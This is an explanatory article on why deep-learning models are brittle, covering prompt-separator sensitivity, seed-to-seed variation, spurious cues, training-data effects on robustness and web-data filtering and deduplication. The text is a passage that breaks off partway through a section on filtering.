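# How training data, preference feedback, loss functions, optimisers and numerical precision make deep-learning systems brittle

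## What brittleness means and how a failure is traced to a training choice

Deep learning builds software by fitting a neural network to examples instead of having engineers write the rules. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit the examples. A large language model is a neural network fitted to text. Given some words, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Deep-learning models score well on average but still fail in ways the averages do not predict. Researchers have traced many of these failures to five training choices: the data, the human preference feedback, the loss function, the optimiser and the numerical precision.

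Brittleness is a large loss of quality, or a change of behaviour, after a small or irrelevant change in the input, the settings or the training run.

One case of brittleness involves a single character in the tests given to language models. These tests often show a few solved examples before the real question, with a separator between examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, without changing the examples or questions. They tested several models, including the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's openly downloadable model.

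| Test | Llama 8B, worst to best separator | Llama 70B, worst to best separator |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 33.7% to 52.0% | 64.2% to 80.2% |
| commonsense-QA | 22.3% to 51.4% | 35.0% to 74.9% |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 41.9% to 47.7% | 67.2% to 69.8% |

Replacing a line break with an ampersand lowers the smaller model's MMLU score by 18 points. The larger model scores higher on every test, but its spread on the commonsense questions is wider, at 40 points compared with the smaller model's 29. Neither model's score changes much on ARC-challenge. Brittleness therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and a single benchmark gives a poor estimate of it.

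A model can be highly accurate and still brittle. In *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) gave seven models more than 60 million questions about whether an item belongs to a list of three or four items. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 94.7% to 99.9%. Llama 3.3 70B, which was right 99.5% of the time, correctly answered whether the set (Hearts, Clubs, Spades) contains East, but got it wrong when Clubs and Spades were swapped.

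Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, turn this into a measurement. They mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0) under many harmless changes to the prompt, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases, and split the variance of the marks in two:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance in marks between questions, since some are harder than others. V_prompt is the variance in marks within a question as its wording changes. The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total variance. For example, if a model is asked two questions in two wordings each, and gets one right both times and the other right only once, its marks are 1, 1, 1, 0. Their variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125 comes from the wording, so the score is two thirds.

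The score was around one half for most of the open-weight models in the study, and above a quarter for two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Each prompt ran only once, so these scores are upper bounds for models whose answers vary by chance. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

### One training run, step by step

To find where in training such a failure begins, one has to know what a training run consists of. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, describe runs that are small by commercial standards (0.1 to 1.2 billion weights) but otherwise conventional. Each run repeats the same loop:

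1. The software draws a batch of text from the training data. Here the pool holds 3.8 trillion tokens of web text, 0.25 trillion of code and 55 billion of mathematics.
2. The network computes a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. The loss function condenses into one number how badly those probabilities fit the token that really came next.
3. Calculus gives the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.
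4. The optimiser turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The standard rule, AdamW, is w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w. Here m is a running average of the gradient and v of its square, η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay (a steady pull towards zero), and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
5. The hardware rounds. This happens throughout the loop, because every result has to fit into a fixed number of bits. Wen and colleagues kept the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format, and the intermediate results in BF16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits. When an update is too small for the format, it vanishes.

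This first phase is called pretraining. In the second phase, post-training, engineers train the model further on sample conversations, then collect preference feedback, which consists of human judgements about which of two answers is better. They typically fit a reward model to these judgements and use its scores to guide another round of training. Post-training also has its own data, loss function, optimiser and number formats, so a defect in a finished chatbot may come from either phase.

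The usual loss in pretraining is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For example, if the text is "The cat sat on the" and the only possible next tokens are "mat", with a logit of 2, and "roof", with a logit of 0, then "mat" gets probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88 and "roof" gets 0.12. The loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13 if the correct token is "mat" and −ln 0.12 = 2.13 if it is "roof". The gradient on each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token was correct. Its size is 0.12 when "mat" is correct and 0.88 when "roof" is, so the gradient is about seven times as large when the model is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

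Pretraining lowers the average of this quantity over the data. Whether an answer stays the same when the separator changes affects that average only to the extent that the data contain such cases.

### Equal scores, different models

Many different settings of the weights reach nearly the same average loss. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data (examples similar to the training data, set aside for testing). These models can still behave very differently on other kinds of data.

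Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days. Case numbers initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so β and D can't be determined separately from early data. The pair β = 0.5, D = 5 and the pair β = 0.4, D = 10 both give a rate of 0.3 per day and fit the first weeks equally well. But infections peak at about 23% of the population with the first pair and about 40% with the second. The forecast depends on where the fitting procedure started.

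The same thing happens with neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. On ordinary test photos they scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, one of several stress tests, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photos did not predict its score on the pixelated ones, so nobody could have used the ordinary test to pick the copies that handled pixelation better.

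The team also retrained BERT, an early language model, with five pretraining seeds and 20 fine-tuning seeds for each. All 100 models were about equally good at judging how similar two sentences are, and their correlation with human judgements lay between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their scores for occupations and the share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

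This suggests that retraining a model with different random seeds can serve as a rough diagnostic. If a wrong cue helps predict the labels in the training data, as in the distribution-shift experiments of the next section, every run should produce much the same defect. A defect that appears with only some seeds is due to chance, because the data and the loss did not determine whether the model would learn it.

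Newer models still have this problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition language model from identical starting weights with six random seeds. On held-out recordings of the same kind as the training data, the word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed that did best on the first test did worst on the second.

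Not everything changes with the seed, though. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of 50 pretraining runs of small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outlier runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The probabilities diverged and then slowly converged again, faster in larger models and never in the smaller ones. They converged more reliably for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words. Like the stress tests, this suggests that training constrains a model's behaviour more tightly in common cases than in uncommon ones.

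A claim that one ingredient caused a failure rests on comparing a run that has the ingredient with a run that lacks it, but two runs of the same recipe would also have differed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) therefore treats reruns of an unchanged recipe as the control for every such comparison. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the variation from the choice of test questions.

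Ginjala and colleagues crossed three seeds with three levels of one design choice, audio compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the error-rate gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. Compression accounted for 90.8% of the variation in the gap between age groups and 87.5% in the gap between men and women. With only one run per compression level, a difference in the ethnic gap that was mostly due to the seed could have been attributed to compression. With about twice as much training data, and more varied data, the seed no longer dominated on most measures, so this noise has to be measured again in each setting.

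### What an ablation can and cannot show

An ablation changes one ingredient of training and holds the rest fixed. If each version is trained with several random seeds, the ablation can show that changing the ingredient affects the failure more than changing the seed does. This finding is causal, but it often sounds more general than it is, because it covers only the setting tested.

Changing one training choice while holding the rest fixed does not always give a fair comparison. Wen and colleagues found that the optimiser Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Using either value for both optimisers makes one look worse for reasons that have little to do with its update rule.

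Failures with joint causes are even harder to trace. If a failure occurs only when a certain optimiser is combined with a coarse number format, changing either one prevents it, so two teams can run sound ablations and identify different causes. Some sudden rises in the loss late in training have joint causes of this kind.

Tracing a failure by ruling out other causes is also risky. In the speech experiments, the seed could affect results through the order of the data or through dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When Ginjala and colleagues turned dropout off, 78% of the seed-to-seed standard deviation on their main measure remained, so dropout was not the main source. They did not attribute the remaining variation to data order because they had not controlled the order in which the graphics chips add numbers, which affects rounding.

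A fix that removes a failure does not prove what caused it. Su and colleagues added one line to the prompt that named the separator, and the average accuracy of Llama 8B on commonsense-QA rose from 29.9% to 57.8%. The line is useful to anyone running the test, but it takes effect after training, so it does not show which training choice made it necessary. They also found that using a line break instead of a space raised the model's attention to the relevant part of the prompt by 25%, which describes how the failure happens but does not trace it to a training choice.

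A failed fix does not rule out a suspected cause either. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on conversations with randomly varied separators, and it did not help. They suspect this was because the conversations contained no worked examples for the separators to divide. The comparison model, fine-tuned with the ordinary line break, also already scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU whichever separator the test used, so there was almost no brittleness to fix. The training cause of separator brittleness remains unknown.

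### Four tests for a fix

A fix can be worth having even when nobody knows why it works, but it needs a track record. Research on optimisers best shows what such a record requires. Although that research mostly measures training speed, the same standards apply to claims about robustness.

1. Equal tuning. The fix should beat a baseline that received as much care as the fix did. Wen and colleagues took a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million weights, adjusted nothing but the learning rate, and made AdamW up to twice as fast. Several rival optimisers had claimed a gain of that size. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that a fair AdamW baseline should tune, including batch size, gradient clipping and precision.

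2. Independent reproduction. Another team should get the same result. Wen and colleagues ranked the optimiser Muon above Mars, a refinement of AdamW, while *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) had Mars ahead. Both teams tuned systematically. Wen and colleagues put most of the disagreement down to batch size, which was at least four times larger in their own runs than in the other team's most thoroughly tuned ones.

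3. Larger scale. The benefit should survive in bigger models. The advantage of the best new optimisers over a well-tuned AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, and the leading commercial models are far larger than that.

4. Use in published training runs. Somebody should have staked an expensive model on the fix and reported it. When Wen and colleagues surveyed the field, the one notable case among the new optimisers was Kimi K2, a large open-weight model whose developers used a variant of Muon. Adoption is good evidence that a method is workable at full size. It is weak evidence about causes, because a production run changes many things at once and almost never comes with a second run for comparison.

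## What the training data covers and which cues it rewards

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Networks learn such cues because using them lowers the training loss, and nothing in the training loop distinguishes them from cues that hold in general.

### Learning the background instead of the bird

The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Two later papers, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) and *Mind the GAP* (2024), list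 the number of training images in each group:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels every land background "landbird" and every water background "waterbird" would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images right, or 95.0%, and the other 240 wrong. It would also score about 95% on a test set with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 50% on one that splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water.

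The counts also explain why training pushes a network towards this classifier. Since 77% of the birds are landbirds, a model that gives every image a 77% probability of "landbird" has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.54. A model that uses only the background can reduce this to 0.17 at best, by assigning probabilities of 98.4% to "landbird" on land and 85.2% to "waterbird" on water. It can therefore remove more than two thirds of the loss without learning anything about birds. The 240 exceptions, 5% of the images, account for 72% of the remaining loss. The network can reduce that remainder by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising the 240 images, and the training loss is the same either way.

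Sagawa and colleagues' results fit this account. They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data, its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it did worst, was only 7.1% on the training images. Some of this early failure may have nothing to do with backgrounds, because waterbirds are also the rarer class. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions. On new images, its average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, so it had not learned enough from the exceptions to handle new ones.

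Spurious cues also arise by accident. In MultiNLI, a language data set, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "no", "never" and "nothing", so these words predict the label "contradiction". Only 1,521 of Sagawa and colleagues' 206,175 training examples pair a negation word with an implication. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the group of examples where it did worst.

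A bigger sample from the same source would leave the cue just as predictive. With ten times as many Waterbirds images and the same split, the network would have 2,400 exceptions to memorise instead of 240, which might help, but the background would still match the label in 95% of images. Weakening the cue requires changing the mix of images or, as a later section describes, using a loss that gives the worst-performing group more influence.

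### Effective robustness

Waterbirds has a deliberately planted cue, so researchers know where to look for the failure, but nobody has a list of the spurious cues in millions of web photos. Researchers therefore measure the difference in accuracy between a familiar test set and a shifted one. Models that do better on the familiar set usually do better on the shifted set too, so a raw score on the shifted set reflects general accuracy as well as robustness.

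*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) introduced a measure called effective robustness to separate the two. One takes many ordinary models, plots their accuracy on the shifted set against their accuracy on the familiar set, and fits a curve β through the points. The effective robustness of a new model f is its height above that curve:

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_familiar(f))

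For example, most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a second set of test photos that researchers collected by repeating the original procedure. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore get about 63% on ImageNet-V2. If it gets 69%, its effective robustness is 6 points.

Among models with more than 76% accuracy on ImageNet, most of those clearly above the curve had trained on far more data than the standard training set contains. But some models with just as much extra data stayed on the curve, so quantity alone did not explain the difference.

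### Why CLIP coped better with unfamiliar images

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions from the web. Its accuracy fell only 6 percentage points from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, and years of work on robust training methods had produced nothing comparable. CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so OpenAI's results did not show which difference made it more robust.

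In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. They ruled out training-set size because, in earlier experiments, training on random subsets had lowered a model's accuracy without changing its effective robustness.

To test whether training on captions makes image models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photos, which already had class labels. They trained one model on the captions and another on the labels. Both had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the caption model from CLIP's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

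They then ran the reverse experiment on YFCC, a more varied collection of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photos on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had similar effective robustness.

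CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a lion". Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of these prompts. Some raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Finally, they considered whether CLIP's contrastive loss, which trains it to match each image in a batch to its caption and each caption to its image, explained the model's robustness. Other models trained with contrastive losses, but only on ImageNet photos, had little or no effective robustness.

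Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. They showed directly that changing the source of the images changes robustness. Their further claim that diversity is what matters is an interpretation, because ImageNet and YFCC differ in many ways and no experiment varied diversity alone. The models were also weak by the standards of the time. The best one trained on the recovered captions alone reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

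Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, dispute what this gain means. They object that ImageNet resembles the training data of a model trained on ImageNet, but not that of a model trained on web photos. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, CLIP's advantage shrank. CLIP may do better on sketches and odd viewpoints because its training data include more images like them, and the result suggests that it has no special ability to generalise beyond those data. On this reading, the training data still explain the gain, but the gain gives no reason to expect robustness to cases the data do not cover.

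### Mixing sources can dilute robustness

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP models trained on six sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and LAION, a large crawl of the web. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit photos gave the highest effective robustness on household objects seen from unusual angles.

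Mixing the sources diluted these strengths rather than combining them. When Nguyen and colleagues took 7.5 million images each from Flickr and LAION, the curve lay between the curves for 15 million images from either source alone. Using all 30 million images gave practically the same curve as the smaller mixture. As they changed the proportions, the curve moved smoothly from one source's to the other's. They could predict where a mixture would land without training on it, by averaging the outputs of two models trained separately on the two sources.

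Adding a second source can therefore make a model less robust to a given known shift than training on the best source alone. A mixture can still be sensible when the shift is unknown, because it avoids the results of the worst source. More data can also raise a model's accuracy on shifted images by moving it along the curve, even if its effective robustness doesn't improve.

### The same pattern in language models

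Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, carried this method over to language models, with losses in place of accuracies. A loss-to-loss scaling law predicts a model's loss on one set of texts from its loss on another:

L_y ≈ K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on general text and L_y is the loss on a test, counted only on the correct answers. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on this data could reach on each, and K and κ set the slope and bend of the curve. With the made-up values K = 1.5, κ = 1, E_x = 2 and E_y = 3, lowering the general loss from 4 to 3 lowers the test loss from 6 to 4.5. Training longer or enlarging the model moves it along its curve, while a change that puts it on a different curve alters how well progress on general text carries over to the test.

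The team fitted these curves to more than 6,000 saved states of models and changed one choice at a time:

- the training text: FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), C4 (a general web crawl) or an uncopyrighted version of The Pile (a collection from many sources);
- the architecture: Llama, a transformer like most current language models, or Mamba, which handles text by a different mechanism;
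- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, with a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 50,000;
- the number and width of the layers, and the length of text the model reads at once;
- the optimiser settings: learning rate, its schedule and weight decay.

The area between the old curve and the new one measures the size of each effect. Changing the data gave an area of 0.22. Changing the architecture, optimiser settings, model size or text length gave 0.02 in each case, and changing the tokenizer gave 0.01.

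The difference is clearer in their direct comparisons of models with about 420 million weights, each trained on about 8 billion tokens. MMLU is the exam test from the previous section, and in HellaSwag a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Training text | Model | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU | Loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
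| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.51 | 3.23 |
| The Pile (uncopyrighted) | Llama | 3.41 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same average loss on general text, but on MMLU the FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.24 and the C4 model 5.33. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the loss far less than changing the training data does. The C4 models are slightly better on HellaSwag, so here too the best data source depends on the test.

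The size of an effect depends on how large a change the researchers made, which limits the comparison. The three collections differ a great deal, while the optimiser settings stayed within the usual range. Removing duplicates from The Pile, a milder change to the data, moved the curve only slightly. The team left out runs with the optimiser Adam because most failed to converge, and the result does not cover newer optimisers such as Muon. Possible exceptions include some published models that use the same matrix for their input and output layers, which did not fit the expected curve. Another possible exception comes from work the paper cites, in which growing a model's depth during training changed the relationship between its loss and its test results.

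Loss on correct answers also does not measure brittleness, because two models on the same curve could still react very differently to a changed separator or a reordered list.

### Experiments in which the model mattered too

Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, argue that robustness depends on more than data. They built a dataset of images with both labels and captions, covering 100 ImageNet classes, and trained more than 25 models on it, varying one factor at a time. They also surveyed over 650 published models.

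In the controlled runs, architecture made a large difference. With about 120,000 training images, a ResNet-50 averaged 42.4% on four shifted test sets, and a vision transformer of similar size averaged 25.6%. With about 2.4 million images, the ResNet-50 averaged 70.2% and the transformer 57.6%. Ordinary cross-entropy on labels did as well as CLIP's contrastive loss on small training sets and better on larger ones. On these 100 classes, a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy on 2.4 million images was about as robust as OpenAI's CLIP version of the same network, which was trained on 400 million. Larger models did better than smaller ones only when there was enough data, and could do worse on the smallest training sets.

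Accuracy also depended on the choice of classes. One model trained on captions scored 74.1% when choosing among the 100 varied classes, 32.4% among all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 8.6% among 100 dog breeds. A robustness ranking from one set of classes may therefore not hold for another.

Feuer and colleagues disagree with Fang and colleagues partly because they report plain accuracy on shifted images, which also rises when a model improves overall. In the comparison with 120,000 images, the vision transformer was already behind on ordinary images, at 71.3% against 87.0%. Their results also show that training data has a strong effect. Two ResNet-50s scored 90.4% and 90.8% on ordinary images, but on shifted images the first scored 51.1% and the second, trained on about five times as many images from more sources, scored 65.5%.

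The measure does not explain everything. Feuer and colleagues argue that some newer architectures no longer follow the old curve, even when the training data are the same. VGG-16, from 2014, scored 25.1% on sketches, while VOLO, from 2021, scored 55.0%. Both learned from the same 1.2 million ImageNet photos, but they also differ in size and training recipe, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

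Controlled runs and surveys can give opposite results. Vision transformers did worse than ResNets in the controlled runs, but they made up 60 of the 100 most robust models in the survey. The controlled runs isolate the effect of architecture, but only for small training sets. The survey includes models trained on far larger sets, but its transformers often also have newer designs, better training recipes and more data, and it cannot separate the effects of these differences. Feuer and colleagues also found that more data was the most reliable way to raise robustness, but each larger training set in their runs added new sources, so quantity and variety rose together.

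The experiments suggest that, among conventionally trained models, the source of the data has the largest and most consistent effect on how well ordinary performance carries over to a shifted test. Architecture and loss still affect ordinary performance, and some architectures may also change how much of it carries over.

### Collecting broader data as a fix

Broader training data clearly outperforms a narrow baseline. For a known distribution shift, however, the mixtures that Nguyen and colleagues tried did worse than the best single source. A team with a particular use in mind should therefore compare several sources, using the same amount of data from each, before pooling them. The next section covers how to select data within a source.

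Other teams have reproduced the basic finding. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP models trained on six different collections were all more robust than models trained on ImageNet photos, with or without captions. That check was not fully independent, because it reused Fang and colleagues' caption-trained models and the two papers share an author. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' language-model results support the general point more strongly, because they come from a separate team and a different kind of model.

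The evidence on scale is better for images than for text. Some of the robust models Crabbé and colleagues studied were trained on two billion images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained language models with at most 420 million weights. They also included published models with up to 20 billion, but those above 1.7 billion were all trained on The Pile or a deduplicated version of it. Any estimate of how far the choice of corpus moves the curve for a commercial-size model is therefore an extrapolation.

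Developers of large models routinely train on text from across the web, but this has not removed brittleness. Llama 3.1, for example, is sensitive to separators. More data can weaken a model's reliance on a spurious cue only if it includes enough cases where the cue fails, and it is hard to know which cases to collect when nobody has identified the cue.

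## Filtering, deduplicating and reusing training data

After choosing a source of text, developers decide which parts of it to keep. Most pipelines for web data discard the bulk of what the crawler collected. Cleaning removes spam and gibberish, but it also changes which subjects, dialects and formats appear in the training data.

### From web pages to training text

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that goes back to 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built English training data from 96 of these snapshots and tested each step by training small models with and without it. Their pipeline works as follows:

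1. Text extraction. Software strips the code, menus and adverts from each page. Common Crawl offers a ready-made text version, but it keeps so much of this clutter that models trained on it do clearly worse.
2. Address and language filters. A blocklist removes adult sites, and a small classifier scores how likely each page is to be in English. About 40% of documents pass the language test, by the count in Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), *FineWeb2*, a later multilingual project.
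3. Repetition and quality rules. Simple counts identify pages that repeat the same lines or phrases, or that don't look like ordinary prose. After this step, 36 trillion tokens remain.
4. Near-duplicate removal. This leaves 20 trillion tokens, or 56% of the previous step.
5. Further rules. These drop pages with too many short lines or too few lines ending in punctuation, for example. They leave 15 trillion tokens (75%), which make up the FineWeb dataset.
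6. Quality classifier. This optional step keeps 1.3 trillion tokens (9%), which make up FineWeb-Edu, the educational collection from the previous section.

To build the classifier, the team had Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades and kept every page that scored at least 3.

Other pipelines use a different order and different thresholds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, give document counts for theirs:

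| Step | Documents left (billions) | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 184.9 | |
| Remove exact copies | 41.4 | 22% |
| Remove blocked addresses | 39.1 | 94% |
| Apply rules | 34.2 | 87% |
| Apply quality model | 23.2 | 68% |
| Remove near-duplicates by wording | 8.0 | 34% |
| Remove near-duplicates by meaning | 6.4 | 81% |

Only 3.5% of the documents remain, mainly because so many are duplicates. The rules remove few pages because the team had loosened them. This step keeps 87% of documents, but would have kept 32.6% with the standard thresholds. One standard rule rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters, which removes garbled text but also pages full of mathematical formulas.

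### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take too long, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash. The FineWeb version first cuts each page into overlapping sequences of five words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two pages together.

A hash function then assigns each sequence a fixed but random-looking number, and the software records only the smallest number on the page. Any sequence in the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the two pages record the same number with probability s. The software repeats this with 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of 8, and treats two pages as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one group:

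P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The software matches two pages 5% of the time if they share half their sequences, 77% of the time at 75% similarity, and more than 99.9% of the time at 90%. It then links matching pages into clusters and keeps one page from each.

Removing more duplicates does not always produce better data. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were barely better than models trained without any deduplication. The team then examined a snapshot from 2013 that had lost about 90% of its text. A model trained on the surviving text did worse than one trained on the removed text, which the team had first deduplicated within the snapshot. The surviving text contained more adverts and lists of keywords, which had no copies elsewhere, while better pages had been removed because later snapshots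 also contained them.

Removing duplicates separately within each snapshot worked much better. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can be harmful.

MinHash also misses pages that share a template but differ in the details, such as salary calculators for different states. To find these pages, the CuraWeb pipeline compares numerical representations of their meaning, and its models did worse without this step. However, 37.5% of matches among the most similar pairs were false. Requiring evidence from several matches before deleting a page reduced the false-positive rate to 28%.

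### What filtering gains at a fixed compute budget

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared training datasets while keeping the model and training recipe fixed. They scored each model on 22 tasks, with 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect answers. Better text extraction raised the score of a model with 1.4 billion weights from 20.7 to at least 24.1.

They also compared ways of choosing the best pages from data already cleaned with rules. The score was 27.5 without further selection. Keeping the pages that other pages link to most lowered it to 26.1, while selecting pages with a simple word-based classifier raised it to 30.2.

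The classifier's success depends heavily on the examples of good text it learns from. Models with 7 billion weights scored 35.7 when their training data was filtered by a classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia-like text, and 41.0 when the classifier was trained on instruction-style text and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. The share of pages kept mattered less. Keeping the best 10% gave a score of 41.0, and keeping the best 20% gave 38.7.

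Filtering has a better track record than most fixes in this field, and several teams have found gains from it. In DataComp-LM, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2.6 trillion tokens. It scored 64% on MMLU, close to Llama 3 8B's 66%, with less than a sixth of the compute. According to Penedo and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 also used classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's. Small differences between filters are less certain, because Li and colleagues could not explore how much results vary between runs.

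The gains also come with narrower coverage. Training a model with 1.7 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu instead of unfiltered FineWeb raised its MMLU accuracy from 33% to 37% and its accuracy on ARC, the school science test, from 46% to 57%. But the model trained on FineWeb was better at predicting text from Reddit, Twitter and general web pages. In the CuraWeb paper's comparison, three subject areas made up 48.2% of FineWeb-Edu's documents and 26.5% of CuraWeb's.

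Models with 3 billion weights averaged 48.1% across ten benchmarks when trained on CuraWeb and 44.3% when trained on FineWeb-Edu. The collections differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to breadth alone. None of these filtering comparisons measured brittleness.

### Uneven gains across languages

Filtering rules designed for English can fail badly in other languages. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones, for example, so a rule about average word length needs a different threshold. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues used statistics on each language to adapt the English pipeline to it automatically. They tested the approach by training separate models in nine languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Thai.

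Filtering improved the results in all nine languages. Deduplication usually helped too, but the gain varied widely and had no clear relation to how much text the language has online. The best confidence threshold for the language classifier also varied. It was above 80% for Arabic and Russian but about 30% for Swahili, where it still removed nearly 65% of the data.

The team then put some duplicates back by repeating pages up to ten times each. It chose pages from medium-sized clusters of copies, because pages with no copies and pages with very many copies failed the quality rules most often. This generally improved the models, including in languages where deduplication had helped little.

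The finished dataset was tested in 14 languages, five of which were not used in designing it, and outperformed earlier multilingual datasets in 11. Some datasets that experts had built for a single language were still better. Filtering cannot make up for the lack of text in small languages. In 70% of the dataset's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model may therefore be trained on plenty of scripture in such a language but almost no everyday conversation.

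### When unfiltered data wins

In the English comparisons above, the filtered collections were large enough that models did not need to repeat them many times. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite situation, with plenty of compute and little text. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters to it, each starting from the raw sample:

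| Filter | Tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Pages in English | 28.2% |
| Pages without excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

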